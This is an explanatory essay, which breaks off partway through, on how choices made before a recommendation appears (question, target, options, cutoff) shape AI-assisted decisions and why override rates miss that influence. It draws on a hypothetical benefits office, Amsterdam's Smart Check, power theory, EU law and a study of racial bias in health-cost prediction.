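# Human influence before the recommendation: framing, options, objectives and thresholds in AI-assisted decisions

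## The stages of an AI-assisted decision

In an AI-assisted decision, a computer system supplies a prediction, ranking or suggestion about a case, and a person keeps some say over what happens. Welfare offices use such systems to pick out claims for investigation, employers to sort job applications, and child protection agencies to decide which reports to follow up. Before an official reaches the familiar step of accepting or rejecting a recommendation on a screen, other people have already settled what the system predicts, what can happen to a case, and how high a score has to be before anything happens. Upstream influence is any effect a person or system has on the outcome before the recommendation for a particular case appears.

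### A benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office receives 1,000 claims a month. A statistical model gives each claim a score from 1 to 10, with 100 claims at each score. By default, staff inspect the claims that score 9 or 10 and the rest go through without inspection, but someone can decide otherwise in either case.

A score is the number a model assigns to a case. The model's target is the measurable outcome that its developers built it to predict. Suppose that in this office the target is whether an inspection would find an overpayment. A score of 10 then means that a claim is among the hundred that the model rates most likely to have an overpayment an inspection would find. The score only ranks claims, so a 10 does not mean that an inspection would certainly find an overpayment, and it does not correspond to a fixed probability.

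The decision threshold, or cutoff, is the score at or above which the office treats a claim differently, in this case 9. The default is what happens to a claim if the reviewer does nothing. Claims that score 9 or above are inspected by default, and claims that score 8 or below are not. An override occurs when a staff member reverses the default. For example, they might skip the inspection for a claim that scored 10, or send a claim that scored 3 to the inspectors.

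### Seven stages, from question to review

Amsterdam built a system similar to the one in this imaginary office. The city began designing Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate, in 2019, and tried it on live applications in 2023. Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model and data on how it had evaluated real applicants. Their account, Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), covers most of the steps from the first idea to the caseworker's desk, so this section can describe the real case alongside the imaginary one.

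A decision begins with a *question*, usually one that senior officials or politicians pose. The benefits office asks which claims to inspect. It could have asked why claimants make mistakes on the form, or which claimants receive less than they are legally owed, and either question would have led to a different system or to none. Until 2007, officials in Amsterdam visited every applicant at home. Later, caseworkers picked out applications that looked suspicious, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said Smart Check was meant to check only the people who needed checking.

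Developers and officials next tend to choose the *target* together, often based on what records the organisation has. Amsterdam had the outcomes of 3,400 earlier investigations, so the model learned to predict what the city's investigators had found. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes with one ethnic group, the model could learn to associate that group with fraud.

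Data scientists, on staff or at an outside vendor, build the *model*. They choose the type of algorithm, the inputs, the weight of each past case and the tests that the result must pass. The Smart Check team used an "explainable boosting machine", whose predictions are easier to trace than those of most models. They gave it 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. But in the first version, which the team ran in May 2022, applicants with non-Western nationalities were still almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as Western nationals. The team then reweighted the training data so that past applicants with non-Western nationalities whose applications contained meaningful errors counted for less, and their Western counterparts counted for more. With the new weights, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants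 were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. A caseworker looking at one application at a time could not have made that change, and might never have noticed that it was needed.

The *options* are the alternatives that the people deciding consider. The benefits office has two: inspect or do not inspect. Phoning to ask for a missing payslip would be a third, and probably a cheap one, but it is available only if a manager or software designer has added it to the workflow. Smart Check also produced one of two labels, worth investigating or not.

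Someone then has to set the *threshold and default*. Managers usually do this with the number of available inspectors in mind, though a vendor's preset value can also remain because nobody changes it. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, applications with the label went to the enforcement department. Those without it stayed with the income support staff, who could still refer them for investigation. The entry doesn't give the score cutoff for the label, although that number would have determined how many applicants came under suspicion.

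The *recommendation* is the first stage that concerns an individual claimant. The earlier stages apply to claims in bulk, but here the software computes the score for one claim and displays it. No person needs to act at this stage, although whoever designed the screen decided what the reviewer sees alongside the score.

*Review* is the job of front-line staff. In Amsterdam's pilot, one enforcement employee checked whether a labelled application deserved investigation, a second investigated it and gave an opinion, and a third, from income support, made the final decision. The register entry concludes that "There is meaningful human intervention before a decision is made." Every step it lists under human intervention comes after the label. That part of the entry omits the officials, data scientists and consultants who spent years shaping the label, although they arguably intervened more than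 the reviewers did.

People affected by the system influenced the model's design but not the decision to pursue it. In the autumn of 2021, the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others outside government. The council's comments led the team to cut the number of inputs and to drop age. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment should stop, calling the algorithm disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead. Pulitzer Center reports that the city scrapped the system when some biases, including one against women, remained in the live pilot. This human decision reversed the whole model, but a count of overridden labels would not include it.

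The division of labour rarely follows the seven stages cleanly. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes a framework by Saxena and colleagues that separates practitioners' discretion, the bureaucratic processes around them and the algorithm. In that framework, the processes shape both how practitioners learn to use their judgement and how well an algorithm fits into the working day. A reviewer in the benefits office may have the formal right to override a recommendation, but if a manager asks for a written reason each time, the manager is also taking part in the review.

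### Simon's intelligence, design and choice

The idea that a decision has stages is much older than AI-assisted decision-making. Its best-known version comes from Herbert Simon, a scholar of organisations and a founder of artificial intelligence, whose books include *The new science of management decision* (1960). Simon distinguished three phases, which *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) defines. In the intelligence phase, the decision-maker recognises a problem and gathers information about it. In the design phase, they structure the problem, set criteria and identify alternatives. In the choice phase, they select one. The phases can overlap, and people go back to earlier ones.

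Simon's phases roughly match the steps in the benefits office. Intelligence covers the question, design covers the target, the model, the options and the threshold, and choice covers the recommendation and the review. Simon later added a fourth phase, also called review, but it follows the choice, whereas staff in the benefits office review a recommendation before it takes effect.

Simon complained that the usual images of decision falsify it by focusing on the final moment. Pomerol and Adam (2008), in *Understanding Human Decision Making*, think the most significant contribution of his scheme is that it made it harder to reduce a decision to the moment of choice. People choose only among actions they have identified and found some information about, so whoever identifies those actions has already narrowed the outcome.

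The structure of the problem matters as much as the list of actions, as a betting puzzle in the same chapter shows. A gambler can bet on one of two horses, Lame Runner or Ate the Wrong Stuff, one of which will win. A bet on Lame Runner pays 50 if the horse wins and loses 5 if it does not. A bet on Ate the Wrong Stuff pays 45 or loses 6. If the gambler draws up a table with the columns "my horse wins" and "my horse loses", Lame Runner is better in both columns and looks like the right bet whatever each horse's chance of winning.

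That table is wrong because "my horse wins" is a different event for each bet. The columns should name the winning horse. Let *p* be the chance that Lame Runner wins. Backing it yields 50*p* − 5(1 − *p*) on average, and backing the other horse yields 45(1 − *p*) − 6*p*. The other horse is the better bet whenever *p* is below 50/106, or about 47%. (Pomerol and Adam attach that fraction to the other horse, which looks like a slip.) A gambler can reason correctly from the wrong table and still back the wrong horse, and a reviewer who checked only the last step would find no error.

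Simon also held that each phase can be a decision in its own right, with its own intelligence, design and choice, and that carrying out a policy means making a more detailed one. In the benefits office, setting the cutoff at 9 is one stage in handling a claim, but it is a whole decision for the manager, who could choose 8 or 10 instead. The inspectors who work out what an inspection consists of are also making policy, on a smaller scale.

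One fair objection to all such schemes comes from *Making Choices Rational* (Meyer and Werner, 2024), which argues that Simon pictured decisions as the work of individuals who calculate consequences, and that organisations often do not behave like that. It cites Robert Burgelman's research on the chip maker Intel, whose strategy changed through internal rules and processes long before management formally decided to change it. It also cites James March's observation that people in organisations often look for the rule that suits their role and situation, without weighing up results. The cutoff in the benefits office could easily have such a history. Perhaps one year the office had enough inspectors to cover claims at two of the scores, and nobody has raised the matter since. The cutoff would still determine who gets an inspection, but it would be hard to name the person who chose it. The seven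 stages are therefore best read as a list of things that get settled, whether or not anyone deliberately decided each one.

### Types and levels of automation

Simon's phases do not specify how people and machines divide the work. For that, engineers have long used the scheme in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It sorts the functions a machine can take over into four types: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A system can automate each type to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

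The level of automation in the benefits office therefore varies by stage. If the software fetches each claimant's records and computes the score, acquisition and analysis are almost wholly automatic. Selection is largely automatic, since the default stands unless somebody steps in. The inspection is manual. Parasuraman and colleagues meant their scheme to help designers decide what to automate and how far. They proposed judging a design first by how it affects human performance, then by criteria such as reliability and the harm its outcomes could cause. They also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

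Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (2025) that most systems that recommend lead people to start from the machine's output and reason backwards to see whether it makes sense. This puts them in a supervisor's role, which designers often create by accident when they meant to support a decision-maker. Asking staff to record their own judgement before they see the score may engage them more, but they then have two separate analyses to reconcile. Holmberg and colleagues point to designs with less automation, such as a system that sets out evidence for and against each hypothesis without recommending one, or a system that only asks the user probing questions. Their argument is conceptual and builds on other researchers' experiments, and they did not test these designs against one another.

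*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal treatment, borrowing from the theory of computation to treat the person as something that a program consults. A consultation counts as real only if the answer can change the possible results, and the power to stop the process doesn't count. This gives three main arrangements. In "trivial monitoring" the person can only halt the machine. In "endpoint action" the machine makes one real consultation, at the end, and the answer is the output. In "involved interaction" it makes several, possibly without a fixed limit. A route planner that offers the driver one route to accept or reject is an example of trivial monitoring. If it offers a list of routes to pick from, that is endpoint action, and if it consults the driver throughout, beginning with where and when to travel, that is involved interaction. The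 benefits office, where staff can turn an inspection into a payment or the reverse, is a case of endpoint action.

The difference between the last two arrangements can be more practical than mathematical. Twenty yes-or-no questions about a journey carry the same information as one choice from a list of 2<sup>20</sup> (over a million) routes. Chiodo and colleagues note that a person can answer the questions far more easily than choose from the list.

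These schemes divide the handling of a case more finely than the phrase "human in the loop" does, but they mostly begin once the system is running. Chiodo and colleagues explicitly exclude human input during training and development, which leaves out the benefits office's choice of target and its development of the model. The definitions of the four types of automation don't exclude those stages, but anyone who applies them to a single claim starts with gathering information, after the office has already decided what to look for.

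People may therefore determine most of what happens in an office where staff never reverse a default, while staff who often reverse defaults may be working through a question that nobody has examined. Outsiders will struggle to tell these cases apart. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that public agencies and private firms control the operational choices that determine outcomes for people's rights, and that outsiders cannot reliably observe their effort, design trade-offs or departures from standards. Overrides tend to be recorded in a case file, but there is usually no record of a target that no one proposed or a third option that never reached the screen. At which stages do people still affect the outcome, and how would one know?

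## What override rates measure and what they leave out

A common way to check whether people still affect automated decisions is to measure the override rate, the share of a system's recommendations or defaults that human reviewers reverse. This definition doesn't specify which cases to count, and the choice can change the rate a great deal. Suppose staff in the benefits office cancel 20 of the 200 inspections the software proposes, and send 8 of the 800 low-scoring, unflagged claims to the inspectors. The override rate is then 10% among flagged claims, 1% among unflagged claims and 2.8% overall, and an office could report whichever figure suited it. From here on, the office's override rate means the share of proposed inspections that staff cancel. For simplicity, the examples also assume that staff leave unflagged claims alone.

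### What the counts are good for

An override rate can expose rubber-stamping. If reviewers handle 2,400 flagged claims in a year and cancel no inspections, their manager has good reason to ask whether anyone reads the files. But the reviewers may simply agree with the software. The manager could find out by slipping in a few claims that plainly should not have been flagged.

Staff may also disagree with the software without saying so. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), real oversight requires that reviewers know they may override the software, and that doing so doesn't harm their careers where managers count how many cases they clear.

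Counts also help locate disagreement. If staff cancel 4 of the 100 inspections at score 10 and 16 of the 100 at score 9, their doubts are concentrated near the cutoff, and the manager might look there first.

Staff who cancel 10% of inspections agree with the software on the other 90%. But agreement alone can't show whether the software changed anyone's mind, unless staff also record a view before they see the score. Suppose they do, and they initially plan to inspect 150 of the 200 flagged claims. After seeing the scores, they inspect those 150 and 30 of the 50 they had meant to let through. Suppose also that a later check finds the software was right about 20 of those 50 claims and wrong about 30, and that staff had changed their minds about 15 claims in each group.

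Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, collect the standard formulas, several of which apply here.

| Measure | Formula | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the system ÷ all cases | 180/200 = 90% |
| Switch rate | Changes from disagreement to agreement ÷ initial disagreements | 30/50 = 60% |
| Relative AI reliance | Cases where a person who was wrong follows correct advice ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the advice correct | 15/20 = 75% |
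| Relative self-reliance | Cases where a person who was right resists wrong advice ÷ all cases where the person was right and the advice wrong | 15/30 = 50% |

For numerical judgements, researchers divide how far a person's estimate moves by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. A caseworker who rates a claim 5, sees a recommended rating of 9 and settles on 7 has moved halfway, which gives 0.5.

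If staff had already planned to inspect the same 180 claims, the agreement rate would still be 90%, even though the software would have changed nothing. Campagner and colleagues therefore consider agreement and switch rates insufficient. They applied a wider set of measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement was as high as 81%, but the AI's influence on decision quality varied considerably between studies.

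Their measures improve on counting overrides, but they define influence as the system's capacity to change a user's mind through its output. This definition excludes whatever people did before that output appeared.

### The argument and its weak point

The case against using the override rate as a measure of total human influence has three premises:

1. People influence a decision if different choices on their part would have led to different outcomes.
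2. Choices before the recommendation make such a difference.
3. The override rate can stay the same when those choices, and the outcomes, change.

If all three hold, the override rate cannot measure total human influence, because the same rate is compatible with different amounts of it.

At the benefits office, for example, the software flags 200 claims a month when the cutoff is 9. Staff reverse 10% of them, or 20, and 180 inspections go ahead. The manager then lowers the cutoff to 8. The software flags 300 claims a month, staff again reverse 10%, or 30, and 270 inspections go ahead. The manager's change to a single setting has added 90 inspections a month, but the override rate is still 10%.

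The weak point is the assumption that staff reverse the same share at both cutoffs. Claims that score 8 are less likely to contain an overpayment, so staff might well cancel a larger share of those inspections. Suppose they cancel 20 of the additional 100. The total is then 40 reversals out of 300, an override rate of 13.3%, and 260 inspections go ahead. The rate has risen by 3.3 percentage points, but nobody could work out from that rise that the manager had added 80 inspections. The argument needs only one possible case in which influence changes and the rate does not.

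Calculating the override rate over all 1,000 claims doesn't fix the problem either. In the original example, the rate then rises from 2% to 3% when the cutoff falls, so reviewers seem to have become more assertive even though they treat flagged claims exactly as before.

Someone could also reject the first premise and say that influence requires an intention, or at least some idea of the consequences. The manager who lowered the cutoff may not have known which claimants it would affect. A later section discusses whether that matters, and until then "influence" means making a difference.

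### Dahl, Bachrach and Baratz, and Lukes

Political scientists had a similar argument about power in the 1960s. Robert Dahl proposed in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He then studied power in practice by examining decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, about urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. *Who Governs?* (1961) reports whose proposals succeeded, whose failed, and who blocked other people's proposals. An override rate is a cruder version of this method because it counts only the blocking.

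Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that people also exercise power when they keep an issue from coming up for decision. One of their examples is a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at a faculty meeting, then says nothing. A record of the votes at that meeting would not include the policy or the professor's objection. Bachrach and Baratz called such outcomes non-decisions. In the benefits office, staff might never raise a proposal to search for underpaid claimants if they expect the director to dislike it.

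Steven Lukes added a third dimension in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He argued that the powerful can also shape what people want or take for granted, so that, unlike the professor, they never form a grievance. Claimants who have never heard of an office that looks for underpayments are unlikely to demand one, and a reviewer who has worked with risk scores for ten years may no longer think of the job in any other way.

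Defenders of Dahl's approach, including Nelson Polsby and Raymond Wolfinger, objected that researchers cannot observe a non-decision. Countless things fail to happen in any city, and a researcher who picks out a few as evidence of power may only be listing the policies they would have liked. Lukes's version is even harder to test because the researcher has to say what people would want if nobody had shaped their wants.

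One answer is to find a comparison, as Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) did with two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago adopted pollution controls in 1949, while Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power helped keep the issue off Gary's agenda without the company having to do much. The comparison is suggestive, though two cities can differ in many other ways.

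The comparison is much easier for some upstream choices. The benefits office can run last month's claims through the same model with a cutoff of 8 and list every claim whose treatment would change, without needing a second city. But the objection still holds for questions nobody asked and options nobody proposed, because the office would first have to decide which of the many possible alternatives to compare.

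### How a proposer can win without a single rejection

Agenda control is the power to decide which questions and options come up for decision. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal used a 1978 model of a public budget to show how valuable it can be. In the model, a setter, such as a school board, makes one proposal, and a voter accepts or rejects it. If the voter rejects it, spending stays at the status quo.

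Suppose the voter's ideal budget is 50, the status quo is 20, and the setter wants 100. The voter dislikes overspending and underspending equally, and so cares only about the distance from 50. The status quo is 30 away. Any proposal between 20 and 80 is closer than that, and a proposal of exactly 80 is just as far away. If the voter accepts when indifferent, the setter proposes 80 and gets it. (If the voter needs a reason to say yes, the setter proposes 79.)

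More generally, when the status quo *q* is below the voter's ideal *v*, the highest proposal the voter will accept is 2*v* − *q*. The worse the status quo is for the voter, the higher the proposal the setter can get approved: up to 60 if the status quo is 40, and the full 100 if it is 0. If the status quo is 60, already above the voter's ideal, the voter will refuse any increase.

The voter rejects nothing in any of these cases. If the voter could amend the proposal, the budget would be 50, so control of the agenda lets the setter raise the budget by 30 when the status quo is 20. The voter has influence too, since without a vote the setter would have spent 100. A rejection rate of zero therefore shows neither the setter's influence nor the voter's.

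In the model, the setter knows exactly what the voter will accept, but real setters guess, and sometimes they guess wrong. Romer and Rosenthal later studied school budget referendums in Oregon, where voters did turn budgets down and boards could then propose another. Some rejections may therefore be better evidence of a setter's misjudgement than of how much power the voters have.

On a scale of intrusiveness, the benefits office's possible checks might be no check at 20, a phone call at 50 and a home visit at 75. A reviewer who thinks a phone call is right for a certain claim, but whose screen offers only a home visit or no check, will approve the visit because 75 is closer to 50 than 20 is. The log records this as agreement with the software. The override rate for such claims could therefore be zero, even though the setter, the person who left the phone call off the screen, determined the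 outcome.

### Where the law locates the decision

Legal rules on human involvement have to specify what the human is supposed to be involved in. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, illustrate the difficulty with a lift. The lift is fully automated if its task is to travel to the requested floor, but if the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger does most of the deciding. They observe that lawmakers tend to focus on the person involved in a particular decision, and argue that this hides the people who design the system, select its training data and pose the question it answers.

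The best-known European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Crootof and colleagues cite a warning by Reuben Binns and Michael Veale that the article covers only the last step, and so may not cover earlier automated steps that narrow a human's choice.

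In December 2023 the EU's highest court dealt with part of that problem. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

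In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The judges relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. They also reasoned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA, the company that calculated the score, would not have to explain it, and the bank generally would not have the information to do so. The judges left it to the German court to determine whether national law provided a valid exception.

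Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding. The same score could presumably be a decision where lenders almost always follow it and one input among several where they do not. An override rate is useful evidence of which is the case. If bank staff almost never approve a loan against a low score, the score probably plays the determining role that the judges described.

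Even so, the ruling moves the legal decision back only one stage, from review to recommendation. Someone at the bank still sets the minimum score, and someone at the agency chose what the score predicts. Neither choice is a decision about a particular applicant. The ruling may make these choices easier to discover, since a person subject to an automated decision has a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it.

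Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that organisations using such systems must also provide competent human oversight. The Act does cover some earlier choices. Article 10, for instance, requires attention to design choices and to assumptions about what the data measure, but as part of data governance. A company could comply with Article 14 without examining them.

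Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the obligations for high-risk systems. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) summarises its final text. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits.

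Article 22 of the GDPR may also change. The European Commission proposed a revision in November 2025. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the revision would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A compromise text from April 2026 kept the prohibition and clarified that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White, 2026) reports that member states agreed on their negotiating position in October and will next negotiate with the other EU institutions.

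Legislators have tried to define what counts as human involvement. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement. A Colorado law on facial recognition, which Crootof and colleagues describe, defines meaningful human review as review by trained people with the authority to alter the decision. A reviewer who merely clicks "approve" would fail both tests, but the tests don't cover who set the cutoff.

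### Whose influence, and whose protection

Upstream influence belongs to people other than the reviewer, so it should be kept separate from the reviewer's own influence. A manager's power over the cutoff doesn't show whether a particular reviewer has any say, and adding the two together would make a powerless employee look powerful. An organisation shouldn't answer a complaint about rubber-stamping by pointing to the judgement its data scientists exercised two years earlier.

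Even given this objection, the override rate does not measure total human influence. This limit also matters for responsibility. *The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026) imagines a recruiter who can override any ranking of job applicants and who answers for every choice, but who never examined the definition of merit behind the ranking. The firm can name the person who signed off, but Walton argues that this person did not exercise the judgement that would make it fair to hold them responsible.

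Some organisations connect the two kinds of influence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes layers of oversight with a hospital example. A radiologist overrides a wrong result and reports the pattern, a clinical safety officer reviews such reports, and a governance committee limits the AI to certain patient groups. If the committee excludes the patients for whom the tool works badly, radiologists will probably have fewer results to override. Their override rate would then fall because their earlier overrides had influenced policy.

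One also cannot simply divide the outcome between the reviewer and the manager, because the effect of each one's decisions depends on the other's. In the benefits office, lowering the cutoff adds 100 inspections if nobody reviews the flagged claims, and 90 if staff cancel 10% of them. Review prevents 20 inspections at the higher cutoff and 30 at the lower one. This dependence is one reason a later section measures influence stage by stage.

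Another objection is that no general setting can anticipate every relevant fact about an individual claimant. A cutoff applies to everyone with the same score, but a reviewer can notice that a supposed overpayment comes from a typing error, or that a claimant missed a deadline because of a death in the family. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, acknowledges that oversight can also happen before a system goes live, but it concentrates on real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because an operator can still step in before the output takes effect.

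This objection is right about what case-level review can do. The 20 people whose inspections staff cancel each month may care far more about those cancellations than about anything the manager did. But this protection depends on reviewers being able to judge independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which a score did not make people's decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them, because participants anchored on the number.

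Review also protects only the people whose cases reach a reviewer, and only from errors visible in a single file. An underpaid claimant may score 2 and go unnoticed. In Amsterdam, the team had to compare many applicants to see that the rate of wrongful flags differed by nationality, and correcting the difference required changing the model. A claimant who scores 8 can ask a reviewer to cancel an inspection because of something in the file, but must take an objection to the lower cutoff to the manager who set it.

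## Posing the question and choosing what to predict

Before anyone in the benefits office could review a claim, people had to decide that the office should look for overpayments and choose how a model would recognise them. People often call both decisions "framing", but they also use that word for how a choice is worded.

### Three meanings of framing

A wording effect is a change in people's choices caused by describing the same options in different words. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In that group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read equivalent descriptions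 that counted deaths instead. Under the first programme 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of that group chose the first programme.

Problem formulation means turning a broad aim into a specific question that a model or analyst can answer. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) discusses an example from American universities in which the choice of question changes both the options and who gets the money. A university with $20,000 a year for scholarships could ask which student most needs the money, and pay one poor student's full tuition. It could also ask which discounts would bring in the most revenue, and offer $5,000 each to four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each would pay the remaining $15,000 a year, for a total of $240,000 from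 all four over four years.

After an organisation settles on a question, it still has to choose a target to predict. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a lender that wants to predict "creditworthiness" and uses the probability of missing a loan payment. Suppose one applicant has a 30% chance of missing a payment but only a 2% chance of never repaying the loan, and another has a 10% chance of missing a payment and an 8% chance of never repaying. Changing the target from missed payments to unpaid loans would make the first applicant the safer one instead of the second.

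Wording affects the outcome only by influencing the person who reads it. But a new question or prediction target can change who appears on the reviewer's list, even if the reviewer treats every list the same way.

### How "quality" became a credit score above 500

Passi and Barocas studied how one prediction target was developed. For six months in 2017, one of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company and conducted more than 50 interviews there. A subsidiary that they call CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

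Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, and others thought it depended on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone a particular dealer would finance. To predict that, the data scientists needed records of dealers' past decisions, but few dealers shared them.

The team turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily in loan approvals. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, because the law barred it from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent. The ranges also overlapped because suppliers had defined them differently. Business analysts then said that a score above 500 was widely thought to make approval much more likely. This let the data scientist sort most of the ranges into two groups, and a good lead came to mean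 a person with a credit score above 500.

Each step was reasonable, and the last one partly served to make the data easier to clean, but together they changed who might hear from a dealer. A model that matched people to dealers would have given nearly everyone some chance of reaching one. With the credit-score target, people with scores below 500 might never have reached a dealer, even if some dealers had lent to people like them before. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching was fairer, since it would have reproduced the dealers' existing biases, while the credit-score target might have led dealers to consider people they had previously passed over. The staff did not explicitly debate any of this.

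The company halted the project because the models did little better than a coin flip on people with scores between 476 and 525. The case is therefore evidence of how people arrive at a target, but not of how this target would have affected borrowers. When a business analyst explained the failure, he talked about how hard it was to tell one bad credit score from another. He was judging the project by its latest target rather than its original aim.

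### A health programme that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study of how the choice of target can affect decisions. It examined commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the software's target was each patient's total medical costs in the following year.

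The researchers obtained the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. The software automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were at or above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The model predicted costs accurately, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably in part because they had poorer access to care. The scores therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

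To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the cutoff. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%, though no actual model produced the higher figure. The researchers also trained three models of their own in the same way, each with a different target, and compared the patients each placed in the top 3%.

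| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

The last three columns give the percentage of each outcome, across all patients, that came from the top 3%. Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of that top 3% who were Black.

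The software referred patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same proportion of each score band at random, the figure would have been 18.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues credit doctors with correcting a small part of the bias, though by their own test (*P* = 0.83) the difference could easily be chance. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

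The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which found the same problem in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Together they tried predicting a combination of health and cost, using the same inputs and training process. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

New York's financial and health departments wrote to the insurer UnitedHealth Group on 25 October 2019, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. They told it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* identifies the algorithm as Impact Pro. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), from the Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth, later advised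 health organisations to state the ideal target before working with any data.

A US federal rule, *45 CFR 92.210* (2024), requires health organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination. The duty depends on a tool's inputs, but the cost-predicting software used age and sex, excluded race, and was still racially biased because of its target.

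### Allegheny County's queue for housing

Choosing a target is harder when people disagree about what "need" means. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has to decide which homeless people should get supportive housing first. Until 2020 its staff used a 45-minute interview with questions about drug use and mental health. The county's own analysis had found that the interview scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services.

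Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, describe the replacement, the Allegheny Housing Assessment. It uses county records to predict whether three things will happen to a person in the next 12 months:

- a stay in jail
- a hospital stay for a mental health or other behavioural problem, paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes
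- four or more emergency room visits paid for by Medicaid

Three models each give the person a score from 1 to 20. The tool groups these scores into bins, adds them up and converts the total into a final score from 1 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk.

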